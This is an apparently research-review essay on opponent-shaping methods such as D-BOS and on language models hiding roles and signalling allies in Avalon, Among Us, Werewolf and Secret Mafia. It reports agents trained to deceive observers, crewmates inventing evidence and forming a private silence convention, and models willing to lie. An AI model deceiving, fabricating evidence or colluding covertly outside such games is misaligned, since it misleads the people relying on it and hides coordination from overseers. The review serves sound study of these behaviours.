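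LOLA needs the opponent's parameters, or an estimate of them based on the opponent's moves. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists other drawbacks: LOLA assumes a particular learning rule, relies on noisy calculations and accounts only for the agent's effect on the opponent's next update. A second family of methods avoids some of these problems by having the agent practise against learning opponents over many training runs.

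In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent, once trained, learns only from its own payoffs and the moves it sees. Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, it ended up cooperating in 16% of rounds while its opponent cooperated in 93%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the games with the agent using its final strategy from the first match onwards, the opponent cooperated in only 14% of rounds, so the higher cooperation depended on how the agent changed its behaviour along the way. When the agent played a copy of itself, both ended up cooperating almost all the time.

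An agent can therefore learn to exploit one kind of opponent and cooperate with another. But this agent met each kind in separate two-player games. Dan, the blind spy, has to deal with Eva and Ben in the same game, often through the same vote.

D-BOS shapes an observer's beliefs instead of its parameters. If there are five possible roles, four numbers describe an observer's belief about the agent, since the five probabilities add up to 1. A neural network has far more parameters. Sane and colleagues show that shaping beliefs and shaping parameters otherwise have the same mathematical structure. Both methods calculate how the agent's behaviour changes the observer's beliefs or parameters, and multiply this by how much the change is worth to the agent.

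Influence on an opponent's habits, as in LOLA, carries over into later games, while influence on beliefs about roles lasts only until the next deal. Sane and colleagues prove that an agent influences an observer's moves only through the observer's beliefs, but the proof assumes that the observer's response to each role is fixed. In their experiments, the observers were still learning, so their responses changed as well as their beliefs.

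### From beliefs to a training signal

D-BOS keeps a table with one row for each observer and one column for each role the agent might have. With only two roles, Dan's table at the start of the blind variant would look like this:

| Observer | Probability that Dan is a spy | Probability that he is in the resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Eva | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Ana | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Clara | 0.50 | 0.50 |

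After each of Dan's actions, the program updates every row b with the formula

new b = softmax(ℓ + log b)

where ℓ lists the logarithm of the action's probability under each role. The softmax function takes the exponential of each entry and scales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose Ben thinks Dan is a spy with probability 0.4, and Dan does something that a spy would do with probability 0.6 and anyone else with probability 0.2. The exponentials are 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so Ben's new probabilities are 0.67 and 0.33.

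This is Bayes' rule, written in a form that makes it easy to calculate how a small change in the agent's behavior would change the observer's belief. If b is the observer's updated probability for the agent's true role, and ℓ is the log-probability of the action under that role, then the derivative of b with respect to ℓ is b(1 − b).

A neural network called the critic then takes the table of beliefs and the agent's own observation and predicts the agent's future reward. It learns to do this from past games, with no built-in rule about whether secrecy is good or bad. If spies tend to win when Eva suspects Dan and Ben doesn't, the critic should learn to predict a high reward for such tables.

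Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent plays for a while with its current habits, and the program records the moves, rewards and estimated beliefs.
2. The critic practises predicting the rewards.
3. For each stretch of k moves, the program updates the beliefs k times and asks the critic to value the result. It then works backwards to find out which small changes in the agent's behaviour would have raised that value.
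4. It averages these changes into a single correction and spreads the correction evenly over the next round of ordinary training.

The ordinary training method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. With the correction, each training step changes the parameters θ as follows:

θ ← θ − α(gradient of the PPO loss + g/M)

Here α is the step size, g is the correction and M is the number of training steps that share it. The setting λ determines how strong the correction is.

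All the players share a network, which can calculate the probability of an action for any role. The correction could therefore make a spy look innocent by making resistance players behave more like spies. To prevent this, Sane and colleagues restricted the correction in some runs to the part of the network that plays the shaping agent's role.

The critic and the table are needed only for training. During a game, the trained agent chooses its moves from its own observation and role, without looking up what anyone believes.

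### Why the agent needs a separate estimate for each observer

The probability of an action under each role depends on what the agent could see at the time, which observers have to guess. Sane and colleagues handle this in two ways. In "canonical" mode, the program uses the agent's own observation for every observer, so they all interpret an action the same way. In "estimated" mode, another small network predicts a different observation for each observer.

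A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose there are two roles, one ally and one enemy, and the value of the beliefs is the ally's probability for the agent's true role minus the enemy's. In canonical mode, making an action slightly more typical of the true role changes this value at the rate

b_ally(1 − b_ally) − b_enemy(1 − b_enemy)

If the result is positive, the agent should act more like its true role, and if it is negative, less.

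| Ally's probability | Enemy's probability | Rate of change | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 | Nothing |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.25 − 0.09 = +0.16 | Reveal more |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.09 − 0.25 = −0.16 | Reveal less |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 − 0.25 = −0.06 | Reveal less |

When the two beliefs are equal, informing the enemy cancels whatever the agent gains by informing its ally. When the enemy is already nearly sure, the agent has little left to hide and can help its ally. The last row is the start of the blind variant, with Eva as the ally and Ben as the enemy, and Dan should keep quiet at that point. In canonical mode, then, an agent can learn when to reveal its role to everyone at the table, but it can't learn to reveal its role to one observer while hiding it from another. Kulkarni and colleagues similarly noted that an agent has no tradeoff to balance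 between observers with identical sensors.

With separate estimates for the ally and the enemy, the two parts of the value no longer have to cancel. Suppose each observer gives the agent's true role a probability of 0.5. If a change in the agent's habits raises the ally's estimate of an action's log-probability under that role by 0.1, and leaves the enemy's estimate unchanged, the value rises by about 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.025, so the agent now has a reason to look for such actions.

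The source of the separate estimates is less clear in Avalon, because nearly everything a player observes in Sane and colleagues' version is public, including past teams, votes and mission results. The private information is mainly whether the player is a spy, whether he is on the current mission and, in the ordinary variant, who his partner is. Predictions for different observers can therefore differ in only a few details. The network also learns to predict what an observer sees, whereas the theory requires a prediction of what the observer thinks the agent sees.

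The network also receives each observer's role as an input. So, unlike a blind spy in a real game, the agent doesn't have to find out who its allies are before the program can shape their beliefs.

Secret mission cards gave Dan his best chance of informing Eva alone, since only she could be sure who had sabotaged their mission. The published D-BOS algorithm would miss this difference between observers because it updates every row as though the observer had seen which card Dan played. The appendix mentions "visibility weights" that could account for what each observer sees, but doesn't say whether the Avalon experiments used them.

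### Long look-ahead and near-certain observers

The estimated beliefs can also drift away from what observers really believe. Let ε be the largest error that the program makes on any one move in the log-probability of the action under any role. Sane and colleagues prove that after k moves, the errors in an observer's probabilities add up to at most

2kε

provided that the estimate was right at the start. If ε is 0.1, meaning that the estimated probabilities of actions are wrong by up to about a tenth, the limit is 0.2 after one move, 0.6 after three and 1 after five. With two roles, a total of 0.6 could mean believing that an observer is at 0.8 when she is really at 0.5. (The limit is cautious, since a slightly sharper argument gives kε.)

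Errors in the correction can grow faster. Sane and colleagues' limit for these contains the factor

k²ε / b_min²

where b_min is the smallest probability that any observer assigns to any role. Looking ahead five moves instead of one makes this part of the limit 25 times as large. If an observer who gave one role a probability of 0.1 now gives it 0.01, it becomes 100 times as large. A second part of the limit, which depends on errors in the estimated observations, grows in proportion to k.

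The method is therefore most reliable when it looks only a few moves ahead and observers are still unsure. Observers who are nearly certain also matter less because they are hard to influence. The rate b(1 − b) is 0.25 for an observer with b = 0.5 but only about 0.01 for one with b = 0.99.

Sane and colleagues use several methods to keep the correction stable. They can mix each belief with an even distribution over the roles, weaken the evidence from each action, or ignore stretches of play that leave an observer too certain. Mixing distorts beliefs in a game where observers can prove a player's role. If 10% of a two-role belief came from the even distribution, an observer who had proved that Dan was a spy would still appear to give him a 5% chance of being innocent.

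### Results in three games

Sane and colleagues compared D-BOS with ordinary PPO and with BBM. They left out LOLA and similar methods because these would have required too much computation. The table gives averages with standard errors for the agent being trained, which plays red in Rescue the General and the Coin Game, and a spy in Avalon.

| Training method | Rescue the General, win rate | Coin Game, points | Avalon, win rate |
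|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.101 ± 0.042 | −4.960 ± 0.147 | 0.343 ± 0.032 |
| BBM | 0.047 ± 0.011 | −5.307 ± 0.285 | 0.243 ± 0.098 |
| D-BOS, k = 1 | 0.185 ± 0.073 | −5.000 ± 0.251 | 0.363 ± 0.110 |
| D-BOS, k = 3 | 0.205 ± 0.138 | −5.013 ± 0.195 | 0.423 ± 0.088 |
| D-BOS, k = 5 | 0.066 ± 0.016 | −4.227 ± 0.848 | 0.413 ± 0.039 |
| D-BOS, separate estimates, k = 1 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.557 ± 0.048 |
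| D-BOS, separate estimates, k = 3 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.507 ± 0.012 |

In Rescue the General, D-BOS with k = 3 won on average twice as often as ordinary PPO. But the difference of 0.104 is smaller than the standard error of the D-BOS result alone, so it could easily be due to chance. All the methods got worse late in training as blue learned to win. According to Sane and colleagues, D-BOS with k = 1 resisted this decline considerably longer than PPO and BBM did.

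Sane and colleagues attribute the poor result at k = 5 to accumulating errors, as their theory would suggest. That may be right, but the theory gives only an upper limit on the errors, and they don't report ε for any of the games. In Avalon, k = 5 did about as well as k = 3, and in the Coin Game it had the best average.

### Why BBM could help in one experiment and hurt in another

BBM had the lowest average in Avalon and the Coin Game, and in Rescue the General it won less than half as often as ordinary PPO. When Aitchison and colleagues introduced the method, however, it raised red's average score in Rescue from −8.71 to −7.21. The Rescue results don't necessarily conflict, because one experiment measured how often BBM won and the other measured red's average score.

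Aitchison and colleagues' score gives red 10 points for killing the general, 5 if time runs out and −10 if blue rescues him. Sane and colleagues instead report how often red won, and they describe a killed general as a red win. Suppose a red soldier never kills the general but delays blue until the time limit in one game out of five, and blue rescues him in the other four. Red's average score is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 10 = −7, slightly better than BBM's −7.21, but its win rate is zero. A disguise that mainly helps red survive and obstruct blue could raise the score without producing more wins.

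The two studies also used different opponents. Aitchison and colleagues tested each red soldier against opponents from all eight of their training runs, so it mostly faced soldiers it hadn't trained with. Sane and colleagues tested theirs against its training opponents, which had already had time to get used to its tricks.

The two studies also used different versions of the game. Aitchison and colleagues built a system for voting out suspected players but switched it off because their agents never learned to use it well. Sane and colleagues describe a game in which players can call a vote near a dead body or a voting button. Aitchison and colleagues also removed a player from a randomly chosen team before half of the training games, so that each side would win sometimes. Sane and colleagues don't mention doing this.

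The length of training may matter too. Aitchison and colleagues trained for 300 million interactions, counting each soldier's moves separately, and BBM's advantage appeared only at the end. Sane and colleagues trained for 150 million "environment steps". If they counted the same way, they trained for half as long and may have stopped before any advantage from BBM appeared.

Sane and colleagues argue instead that BBM makes an agent so artificially cautious that observers easily see through it. This is possible, but they don't report what observers believed about the BBM agents. Their evidence that BBM does worse than ordinary training is also weak. In Rescue the General, the difference is only slightly larger than its standard error, and in Avalon the two are about equal.

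They also call BBM "myopic" because it calculates its bonus one move at a time. But the agent learns to maximise its total present and future reward, including the bonuses, so it can accept a small penalty now for a larger bonus later.

### A Coin Game without allies

In the original Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. Each player gets 1 point for any coin but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of his colour. If both take every coin they can, they average zero points. Foerster and colleagues found that naive learners did this, while pairs of LOLA agents learned to take coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. When each LOLA agent had to estimate the other's parameters from its moves, the share fell to about 60%.

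Sane and colleagues' version has one red player and three blue players on a five-by-five grid, and each game lasts 30 steps. Red is secretly either selfish or altruistic. It gets 1 point for any coin it takes, except that an altruistic red gets nothing for a blue coin. The blue players share a loss of 2 points whenever red takes a blue coin, and red loses 2 points whenever a blue player takes a red coin.

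D-BOS made little difference here. With k = 5, red averaged 0.73 points more than with ordinary PPO, but the standard error of the difference is 0.86. Sane and colleagues suggest that shaping is difficult because red's role changes from game to game and movement reveals little. Changing roles can't be the whole explanation, since roles in Avalon also last for only one game.

The payoffs suggest another reason. A blue player gets a point for any coin and loses nothing by taking a red one, so it should go for every coin it can reach, whatever it believes about red's role. That belief, which D-BOS tries to shape, might help it guess which coins red will chase but is otherwise of little use. The three blue players also have the same interests, so red has no ally to inform while it misleads an enemy.

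Lee and colleagues had trouble with the Coin Game for a different reason. Their learned rule had steered a naive opponent effectively in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the two-player Coin Game it behaved like an ordinary learning rule. They think this was because the rule could only scale ordinary updates up or down, which limited how much it could shape an opponent.

### Avalon, run by run

The best results for D-BOS come from Avalon, where Sane and colleagues trained each method three times. They give the individual results for four of the methods:

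| Training method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.343 |
| BBM | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.243 |
| D-BOS, separate estimates, k = 1 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.557 |
| D-BOS, separate estimates, k = 3 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.507 |

Every run with separate estimates beat every run with ordinary PPO or BBM. If k = 1 with separate estimates were no better than ordinary PPO, its three runs would all beat ordinary PPO's only one time in 20. But with so few runs, the size of the advantage is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 4.3 standard errors either side of the average, and the interval for D-BOS (0.35 to 0.76) overlaps the one for ordinary PPO (0.21 to 0.48).

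The evidence for D-BOS without separate estimates is much weaker. At k = 3 it beat ordinary PPO by 0.08, less than the standard error of the difference. The best average came from separate estimates with k = 1, so the results don't support Sane and colleagues' claim that looking several moves ahead is necessary.

It's unclear how much of the improvement came from the separate estimates. They raised the average from 0.363 to 0.557 at k = 1, which is 1.6 times the standard error of the difference, and from 0.423 to 0.507 at k = 3, which is less than one standard error. D-BOS agents with separate estimates also did worse than the others early in training but recovered later.

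None of the spies played especially well. Johansson argues that spies who know each other can guarantee a 70% chance of winning five-player Avalon without Merlin by following a simple plan. The guarantee assumes the usual mission sizes and doesn't necessarily hold for blind spies. In the best of the 12 runs in the table, the spies won 65% of games. D-BOS may have helped them correct basic mistakes, which doesn't require skill at managing two audiences.

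### Did the spy inform its partner while misleading the resistance?

Sane and colleagues say that D-BOS with separate estimates learned to "simultaneously deceive adversaries and coordinate with allies". Their experiments don't test this directly.

This version of Avalon has no Merlin, and the trained agent was always a spy. In the ordinary variant, the spies already know each other, so the agent only has to hide its role from three opponents, and any coordination with its partner is about plans rather than identifying each other.

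In the blind variant, the trained spy would have a reason to be recognised by one player and not by the others. But Sane and colleagues don't say which variant produced the win rates. If it was the ordinary one, the experiment tested concealment against several observers. If it was the blind one, the higher win rate might reflect better signalling between the spies, among other possible causes.

Telling these apart would require knowing what the partner and the resistance players believed. Sane and colleagues report win rates, but not the partner's and the enemies' beliefs separately. Kulkarni and colleagues' goal difference measures how much more the friendly observer learned than the hostile one. A similar measure would be easy to calculate for D-BOS, whose table already has a row for each observer. However, the table contains only the program's estimates, so researchers would also have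 to check them against the observers' actual beliefs or behaviour.

A spy can win more often without any change in who believes what. He might choose better moments to sabotage, or vote in ways that get more spies onto missions. The correction might also improve training by giving the agent another estimate of which situations are valuable. Comparing win rates can't show which of these happened.

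All the players in a run learned together, and Sane and colleagues then stopped their learning and measured how often the spies won, so the spies may also have exploited weaknesses that only these opponents had. If the spies signalled to each other, they may have used a private convention that strangers wouldn't understand, as the Hanabi programs did. Sane and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the strategies would work against unfamiliar opponents.

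A better test would use the blind variant and give the trained spy a partner from a second training run and opponents from a third. Before and after each of the spy's moves, it would record how likely the partner and each opponent thought he was to be a spy. No such test or replication of the original results seems to have appeared by November 2026.

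## How well do language models hide from enemies and signal to allies?

Most of the agents described so far could only vote, move or switch on a light. Language models can also talk, which gives Merlin many more ways to guide her allies, but also to reveal her identity to her enemies by accident.

### What talking adds

Players who can talk can claim a role, accuse or vouch for others, or drop hints. The whole table hears what they say, so Bayes' rule limits what they can signal with words just as it does with votes, but words also let them give reasons.

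Suppose Ana is Merlin and wants Ben and Clara to distrust Dan. If she accuses him before the first mission, she has no evidence to cite. An ordinary resistance player might do this 5% of the time and Merlin 20%, so Dan's estimate of the chance that she is Merlin rises from 33% to 67%. If she waits until Dan has been on a failed mission, an ordinary player might accuse him 40% of the time and Merlin 60%, so his estimate rises only to 43%. But Ben has also seen the mission fail, so her accusation gives him less new information.

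What Ana says also has to fit her votes, her earlier statements and what an ordinary player could know. If she claims to have no opinion about Dan and then rejects every team he is on, both Ben and Dan can notice the inconsistency.

*The Stackelberg Speaker*, a 2025 paper on persuasive speech in these games, includes a sample game that shows how slight a hint can be. Merlin approves a team that he knows includes the Assassin, perhaps to disguise his role or perhaps by mistake, and the mission fails. The next proposed team includes the other evil player, and Merlin says, "I am not certain about this team."

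Detecting a lie doesn't reveal which side the liar is on. *Looking Into The Past* (2026) tests whether models can spot deceptive messages in Avalon chat, and warns them in the instructions that Merlin may lie too. One example of a deceptive message includes "i'm not sure about anyone at this point", which either a spy protecting a partner or Merlin hiding what he knows might say.

### Separating beliefs from speech

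Researchers began testing language models in Avalon in 2023. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) reports that models in one early test, AvalonBench, gave away their private information. Another 2023 project, Recursive Contemplation (ReCon), had a model draft a statement, consider how the other players would take it, and revise it.

Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, compared ReCon with newer reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. They also built an agent of their own, GRAIL, in which the language model doesn't have to keep track of who is probably evil. GRAIL works as follows:

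1. A small neural network estimates each player's role from the teams, votes and mission results. It learned to do this from more than 100,000 recorded games, without their chat.
2. A language model reads the conversation and says whether the probability that a given player is evil should be higher, lower or the same. The program turns the answer into a modest adjustment, which it allows to grow as the game goes on.
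3. The program combines both kinds of evidence with the rule that exactly two players are evil.
4. A fixed rule approves a team only if every member is more likely good than evil.
5. The language model receives these beliefs and writes what the agent says.

A simple puzzle shows why the researchers moved the calculation out of the language model. Two of five players are evil. A mission with players 1 and 2 fails, and so does one with players 3 and 4. Each pair must contain one evil player, so player 5 must be good. Two smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 failed to work this out.

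The researchers then ran 20 six-player games for each pairing, with four good agents against two evil ones and no Merlin. Both GRAIL and ReCon used GPT-4.1.

| Good team | Wins against ReCon | Wins against DeepSeek-R1 | Wins against o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 45% | 70% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% | 70% | 90% |
| ReCon | 15% | 50% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 5% | 25% | 50% |

The results of GRAIL and the full-size DeepSeek-R1 differed by only two games out of 60, although DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than ten times as much text. GRAIL still won 75% of its games with a small language model and without using the conversation as evidence. Votes and missions seem to have supplied most of the information it needed.

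Every good team in the table did worst against ReCon, the only evil team whose method includes checking how its words will sound to others. Such checking may help with concealment, but the evil teams also ran on different models, so the method may not be the reason.

In the study with people, two humans on the evil side played against one human and three copies of an agent on the good side. The 44 participants didn't know that some players were programs. The good side won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL (67%) and 4 of 15 with o4-mini (27%). The difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054), and the human opponents were novices. Participants rated GRAIL's comments as more helpful than those of the good human players, though the researchers note that its messages were repetitive and easy to recognise as a program's.

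GRAIL inferred players' roles with less confidence when the evil players were human, which Rahimirad and colleagues take as a sign that people deceive better than language models do. But GRAIL played only on the good side, and Merlin was left out, so it had no secret identity to protect. The researchers say playing Merlin would require second-order theory of mind, which GRAIL doesn't have.

### Training models to listen and speak

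GRAIL's language model never learned from the games it played, but in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues trained a small language model through play. It learned to discuss who the impostor was in a version of Among Us, where four crewmates and one impostor move between rooms. When a crewmate reports a body, the survivors each speak twice and then vote.

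After every message, the program asks each crewmate whom it would vote for. It uses the answers in two ways. To teach listening, it trains crewmates to give the real impostor a higher probability. To teach speaking, it pays the last speaker

reward = B(after the message) − B(before the message)

where B is the sum of the probabilities that the surviving crewmates assign to the real impostor. If three crewmates each give it 0.3 and a message moves them to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the speaker earns 0.3. Impostors in training get the same amount with the opposite sign.

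Crewmates trained this way won about twice as often as crewmates trained only to win, and more than three times as often as an untrained model over four times their size. Most of the improvement came from listening, and the speaking reward added comparatively little. Crewmates learned to accuse suspects and give evidence, such as who had left the room where the body lay. They sometimes made up this evidence to get the right player ejected.

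When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes developed a private convention of staying silent. Their silence identified them to one another, and they voted out the impostor, the only player who spoke. To prevent this, the researchers kept one crewmate from learning, so the others could no longer rely on every crewmate to stay silent.

The speaking reward measures how a message changes teammates' beliefs, which win rates can't show. Unlike Merlin in Avalon, though, a crewmate can speak plainly without giving away its role, because the impostor already knows everyone's role.

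Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, distinguish "social reading" (working out roles) from "social influence" (changing what others do). When they rewarded models only for winning, training was unstable in most of the six games. Rewards for more specific skills worked better. One 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at telling good from evil players in Avalon rose from about 55% to 78%. In a separate test, models spoke once before a vote on a team, and training increased the share of votes that went in their favor by 11 to 21 percentage points.

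Zhang and colleagues also trained a player to hide an ally. In One Night Werewolf, the Minion knows who the werewolf is and tries to turn the vote against someone else. By the end of training, the werewolf side's win rate had risen by 48 percentage points with one model, 16.5 with another, and only 4 to 6 with the other three. Success here shows that the Minion can mislead the village, which doesn't require telling the werewolf anything.

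In full games, the researchers trained all the players on one side together, rewarding them for both reading and influencing other players. The trained side's win rate in Avalon rose from near zero to between 65% and 75%. In nine-player Werewolf, the trained good side played 100 games against each of nine other models and won between 72% of games (against Kimi-K2.5) and 96% (against Qwen3-4B).

In that last test, the werewolves were unfamiliar opponents, but the same trained model controlled all the good players. The good players' success at getting others to follow their votes may therefore depend partly on habits that only copies of the same model share, as in Hanabi. The paper labels one training curve a placeholder, so some details may change.

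### Leaks and reluctant liars in Secret Mafia

*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a public competition held for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, which included a six-player game called Secret Mafia. The game has two mafiosi, two ordinary villagers, a detective, and a doctor who can protect a player at night. Entries ranged from small models that teams had trained on game records to larger models with elaborate instructions. The competition included 6,214 games of Secret Mafia, 882 of them in the final stage, which had 55 agents.

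Some agents gave away their own roles because parts of their private reasoning ended up in their public messages. Mafiosi revealed who their partners were, and doctors and detectives disclosed their abilities. The main analysis describes these leaks but doesn't count them. Several teams addressed the problem by having the model write its reasoning in a private block and using a program to pass on only the part meant for the other players. This filter keeps a model from accidentally stating its role, but a carefully worded accusation can still show that the speaker knows too much.

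Several teams found that their models tended not to lie outright when playing as the mafia, apparently because their general training had taught them to be truthful.

The mafiosi nevertheless won more often than any other role. One team raised its villagers' win rate from 16% to 60%, while its mafiosi won 88% to 96% of their games. But the rules favour the mafia so strongly that a high win rate says little about skill at hiding. Suppose the doctor saves nobody and each vote eliminates a random player:

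1. After the first night, two of the five survivors are mafiosi.
2. The first vote hits a mafioso two times in five. If it misses, the mafiosi are half of the survivors and win.
3. After the second night, one of the three survivors is a mafioso, and the second vote hits him one time in three.

The villagers win 2/5 × 1/3 of such games, or 13%, and the mafia wins 87%. The villagers' improvement to 60% is therefore more impressive than the mafia's 88% to 96%, although both results also depend on the opponents.

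The final rankings are also hard to interpret because half of the final-stage games contained an invalid action, such as an attempt to protect a dead player. The top agent in the small-model division made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but at least one opponent made an error in 129 of them, and 61 ended because of an opponent's error. Games cut short averaged fewer than three turns, compared with the usual 8 to 12. *MINDGAMES* concludes that the rankings mostly reflect which agents could survive other agents' mistakes.

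### Good reasoning, poor communication

*M3-BENCH* includes a seven-player game of Werewolf with two werewolves, four villagers and a seer, who checks one player's identity each night. The researchers tested 50 people and 11 models, with 50 games for each pairing of a model and an opponent. They used fixed rules to score what players did, and Claude Opus 4.5 to score the reasons players gave for their decisions and what they said to others. The table shows some of the Werewolf scores, out of 100.

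| Player | Actions | Stated reasoning | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87 | 83 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83 | 87 | 93 |
| GPT-5.1 | 80 | 84 | 90 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84 | 88 | 78 |
| GPT-5 pro | 76 | 91 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 70 | 92 | 62 |

The last three models in the table, which are set up to reason at length, gave the best reasons but communicated much worse than people or the other two models. People scored best for actions.

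Claude judged its own messages along with everyone else's, but the researchers got the same general pattern from a different judge. A bigger problem is that the communication score covers whether players later act as they said they would, along with clarity, credibility, and persuasiveness. A werewolf who promises to protect the village and then kills a villager may lose points for a lie that good play requires.

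The main results also give one score for the whole game, so they don't show whether a model was better as a werewolf or as a seer. The seer's results would be especially useful, because he has to tell the villagers what he knows before the werewolves find out who he is. The newest OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in the table date from November 2025, and later ones may communicate better.

### How often does the Assassin find Merlin?

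In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had GPT-5.1 play every role in 188 games of Avalon. Ellawela instructed Merlin to guide the good side subtly without revealing what he knew, and evil players to deceive while appearing trustworthy. In most of the games, players kept notes about one another from earlier games.

One set of 60 games varied the number of players and used the model's lowest reasoning-effort setting. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Ellawela reports. The last column shows how many times, on average, the evil side would find Merlin by naming a good player at random.

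| Players | Games in which good passed three missions | Merlin found | Expected from blind guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 of 10 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 7 of 10 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 7 | 5 of 10 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 0 of 10 | No guess | No guess |
| 9 | 5 of 10 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| All | 25 of 60 | 5 | 6.00 |

The evil side found Merlin 5 times in 25 attempts, no better than chance. Merlin may have hidden well, but he may also have used his knowledge so little that there was nothing to notice. Replaying the games with a Merlin who doesn't know who is evil, and seeing how many fewer missions succeed, would help tell these apart, but Ellawela didn't run this comparison. The five-player groups passed three missions in five of their ten games. A group that ignored Merlin could guarantee a 30% chance of doing this, but ten games are too few to show that he helped.

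Another 18 games, all with five players, varied the reasoning effort. The evil side found Merlin in 2 of 3 attempts at low effort, 3 of 4 at medium effort, and every time at high effort, where it had three or four attempts. Blind guessing would do this well less than 1% of the time. Merlin was also found far more often than the one time in three expected when both sides play optimally and can talk privately. The good side won only 2 of the 18 games, and none of the six at high effort.

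All the players in a game had the same effort setting, so more effort may have made the Assassin better at identifying Merlin or made Merlin easier to identify. Ellawela considers the samples too small for strong conclusions. The low-effort results are also inconsistent, with the Assassin identifying Merlin in 2 of 3 attempts here and 1 of 5 in the earlier five-player games.

Zhang and colleagues' training experiments suggest that models learn to identify Merlin more easily than they learn to play him. They trained a model in one Avalon role at a time, rewarding it only when its side won. The Assassin improved clearly and steadily, while Merlin, the ordinary good player and the ordinary evil player did not. The Assassin's reward depends heavily on one guess. Merlin has to influence votes, choose his words and stay hidden, and he can't work out from a single win or loss at the end which of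 these he did well. The other players didn't learn, so the Assassin may have learned to spot one particular Merlin's habits. Zhang and colleagues report how the Assassin's reward changed, but not how often it identified Merlin.

Percival's task of telling Merlin from Morgana could directly test signalling to an ally. Ellawela's games with six or more players include both characters, but the results don't show how often Percival chose correctly. *InMind* (2025), which examines whether models can pick up individual people's reasoning styles, also uses games with Percival and Morgana. Researchers could ask Percival and the Assassin after every message who they think Merlin is, much as Sarkar and colleagues question their crewmates. None of these studies reports whether Merlin's words help his allies more than his enemies.

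| Study | Player who must hide and also inform allies | What the results show about this player |
|---|---|---|
| Rahimirad and colleagues | None | Nothing |
| Sarkar and colleagues | None | Nothing, though training tracks teammates' beliefs |
| *MINDGAMES* | Detective | How often he wins compared with other roles |
| *M3-BENCH* | Seer | Only a score for all roles together |
| Zhang and colleagues | Merlin | Whether training makes his side win more often |
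| Ellawela | Merlin and Percival | How often the evil side finds Merlin |

Researchers often leave Merlin out to simplify the game. *AVCORP* (November 2026) models both what a player believes and what the player thinks others believe. But it too removes Merlin and the Assassin, and it focuses on a good player who tries to detect lies.

### Reasoning about beliefs or learned habits of play?

A model might win a hidden-role game by working out what each player knows and will conclude, or by repeating what people usually say and do in such games. Olson and colleagues suspect that familiar games encourage repetition, because there are many strategy guides online for Avalon and similar games.

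Researchers invented a new hidden-role game, LieCraft, in which five players secretly choose before each mission whether to cooperate or defect. Only defectors see what everyone has chosen. The same rules apply in ten settings, such as a hospital or an insurance company. All 12 models that the researchers tested were willing to conceal their intentions and lie, so models don't need a well-known game to deceive. However, a model can tell a plausible lie in a new setting without considering what each listener already knows.

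In 9 of Ellawela's 12 games at medium or high effort, evil players let early missions succeed to build trust, then sabotaged a later one. They did this in none of the six games at low effort. This looks like planning around what other players will believe. But human players already know this tactic as "sleeper agent", so GPT-5.1 may have learned it from its training data and only needed more time to apply it.

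Zhang and colleagues provide some of the better evidence for reasoning. After training, one model's accuracy at judging who was good rose from 58% to 71% at the first mission, from 48% to 85% at the second, and from 41% to 80% at the third. It improved more at the second and third missions, when there was more evidence to use, which we would not expect if it had merely learned which answers were common.

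Without training the models, Zhang and colleagues also asked them to write down who they thought was evil and what effect they wanted their words to have. This raised the good side's win rate in Werewolf for all five models, by 3 to 13 percentage points. For one model, asking for both raised the win rate from 21% to 34%, but asking only about the intended effect lowered it to 12%. What the models wrote about others' roles therefore seems to have affected how well they played.

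Other results look more like habit. Sarkar and colleagues' impostors copied the way crewmates talked. In Rahimirad and colleagues' games, a 405-billion-parameter Llama model did worse than a 70-billion-parameter one because it tended to agree when evil players asked to join a team. One Secret Mafia team gave its model a module for remembering and deducing, and the model's win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. The win rate rose to 45% only after the team trained the model on records of a stronger model using the module.

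GRAIL, which roughly matched DeepSeek-R1, also shows that a good player can win without thinking about what others believe about her. High win rates in games without Merlin are therefore weak evidence of second-order theory of mind, even when the model writes long explanations. *M3-BENCH* similarly notes that its reasoning scores measure the explanations a model gives and may not reflect how it reached its decisions.

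There is fairly good evidence that trained models can infer roles from what other players do, but much weaker evidence that they choose their words by considering what different listeners will conclude. A direct test in Avalon would keep the players, cards and conversation so far the same and change only whether the Assassin gets to guess who Merlin is at the end. A model that considers its listeners should speak openly as Merlin when there is no guess and more carefully when there is one. If its hints are equally vague in both games, it is probably following a habit.
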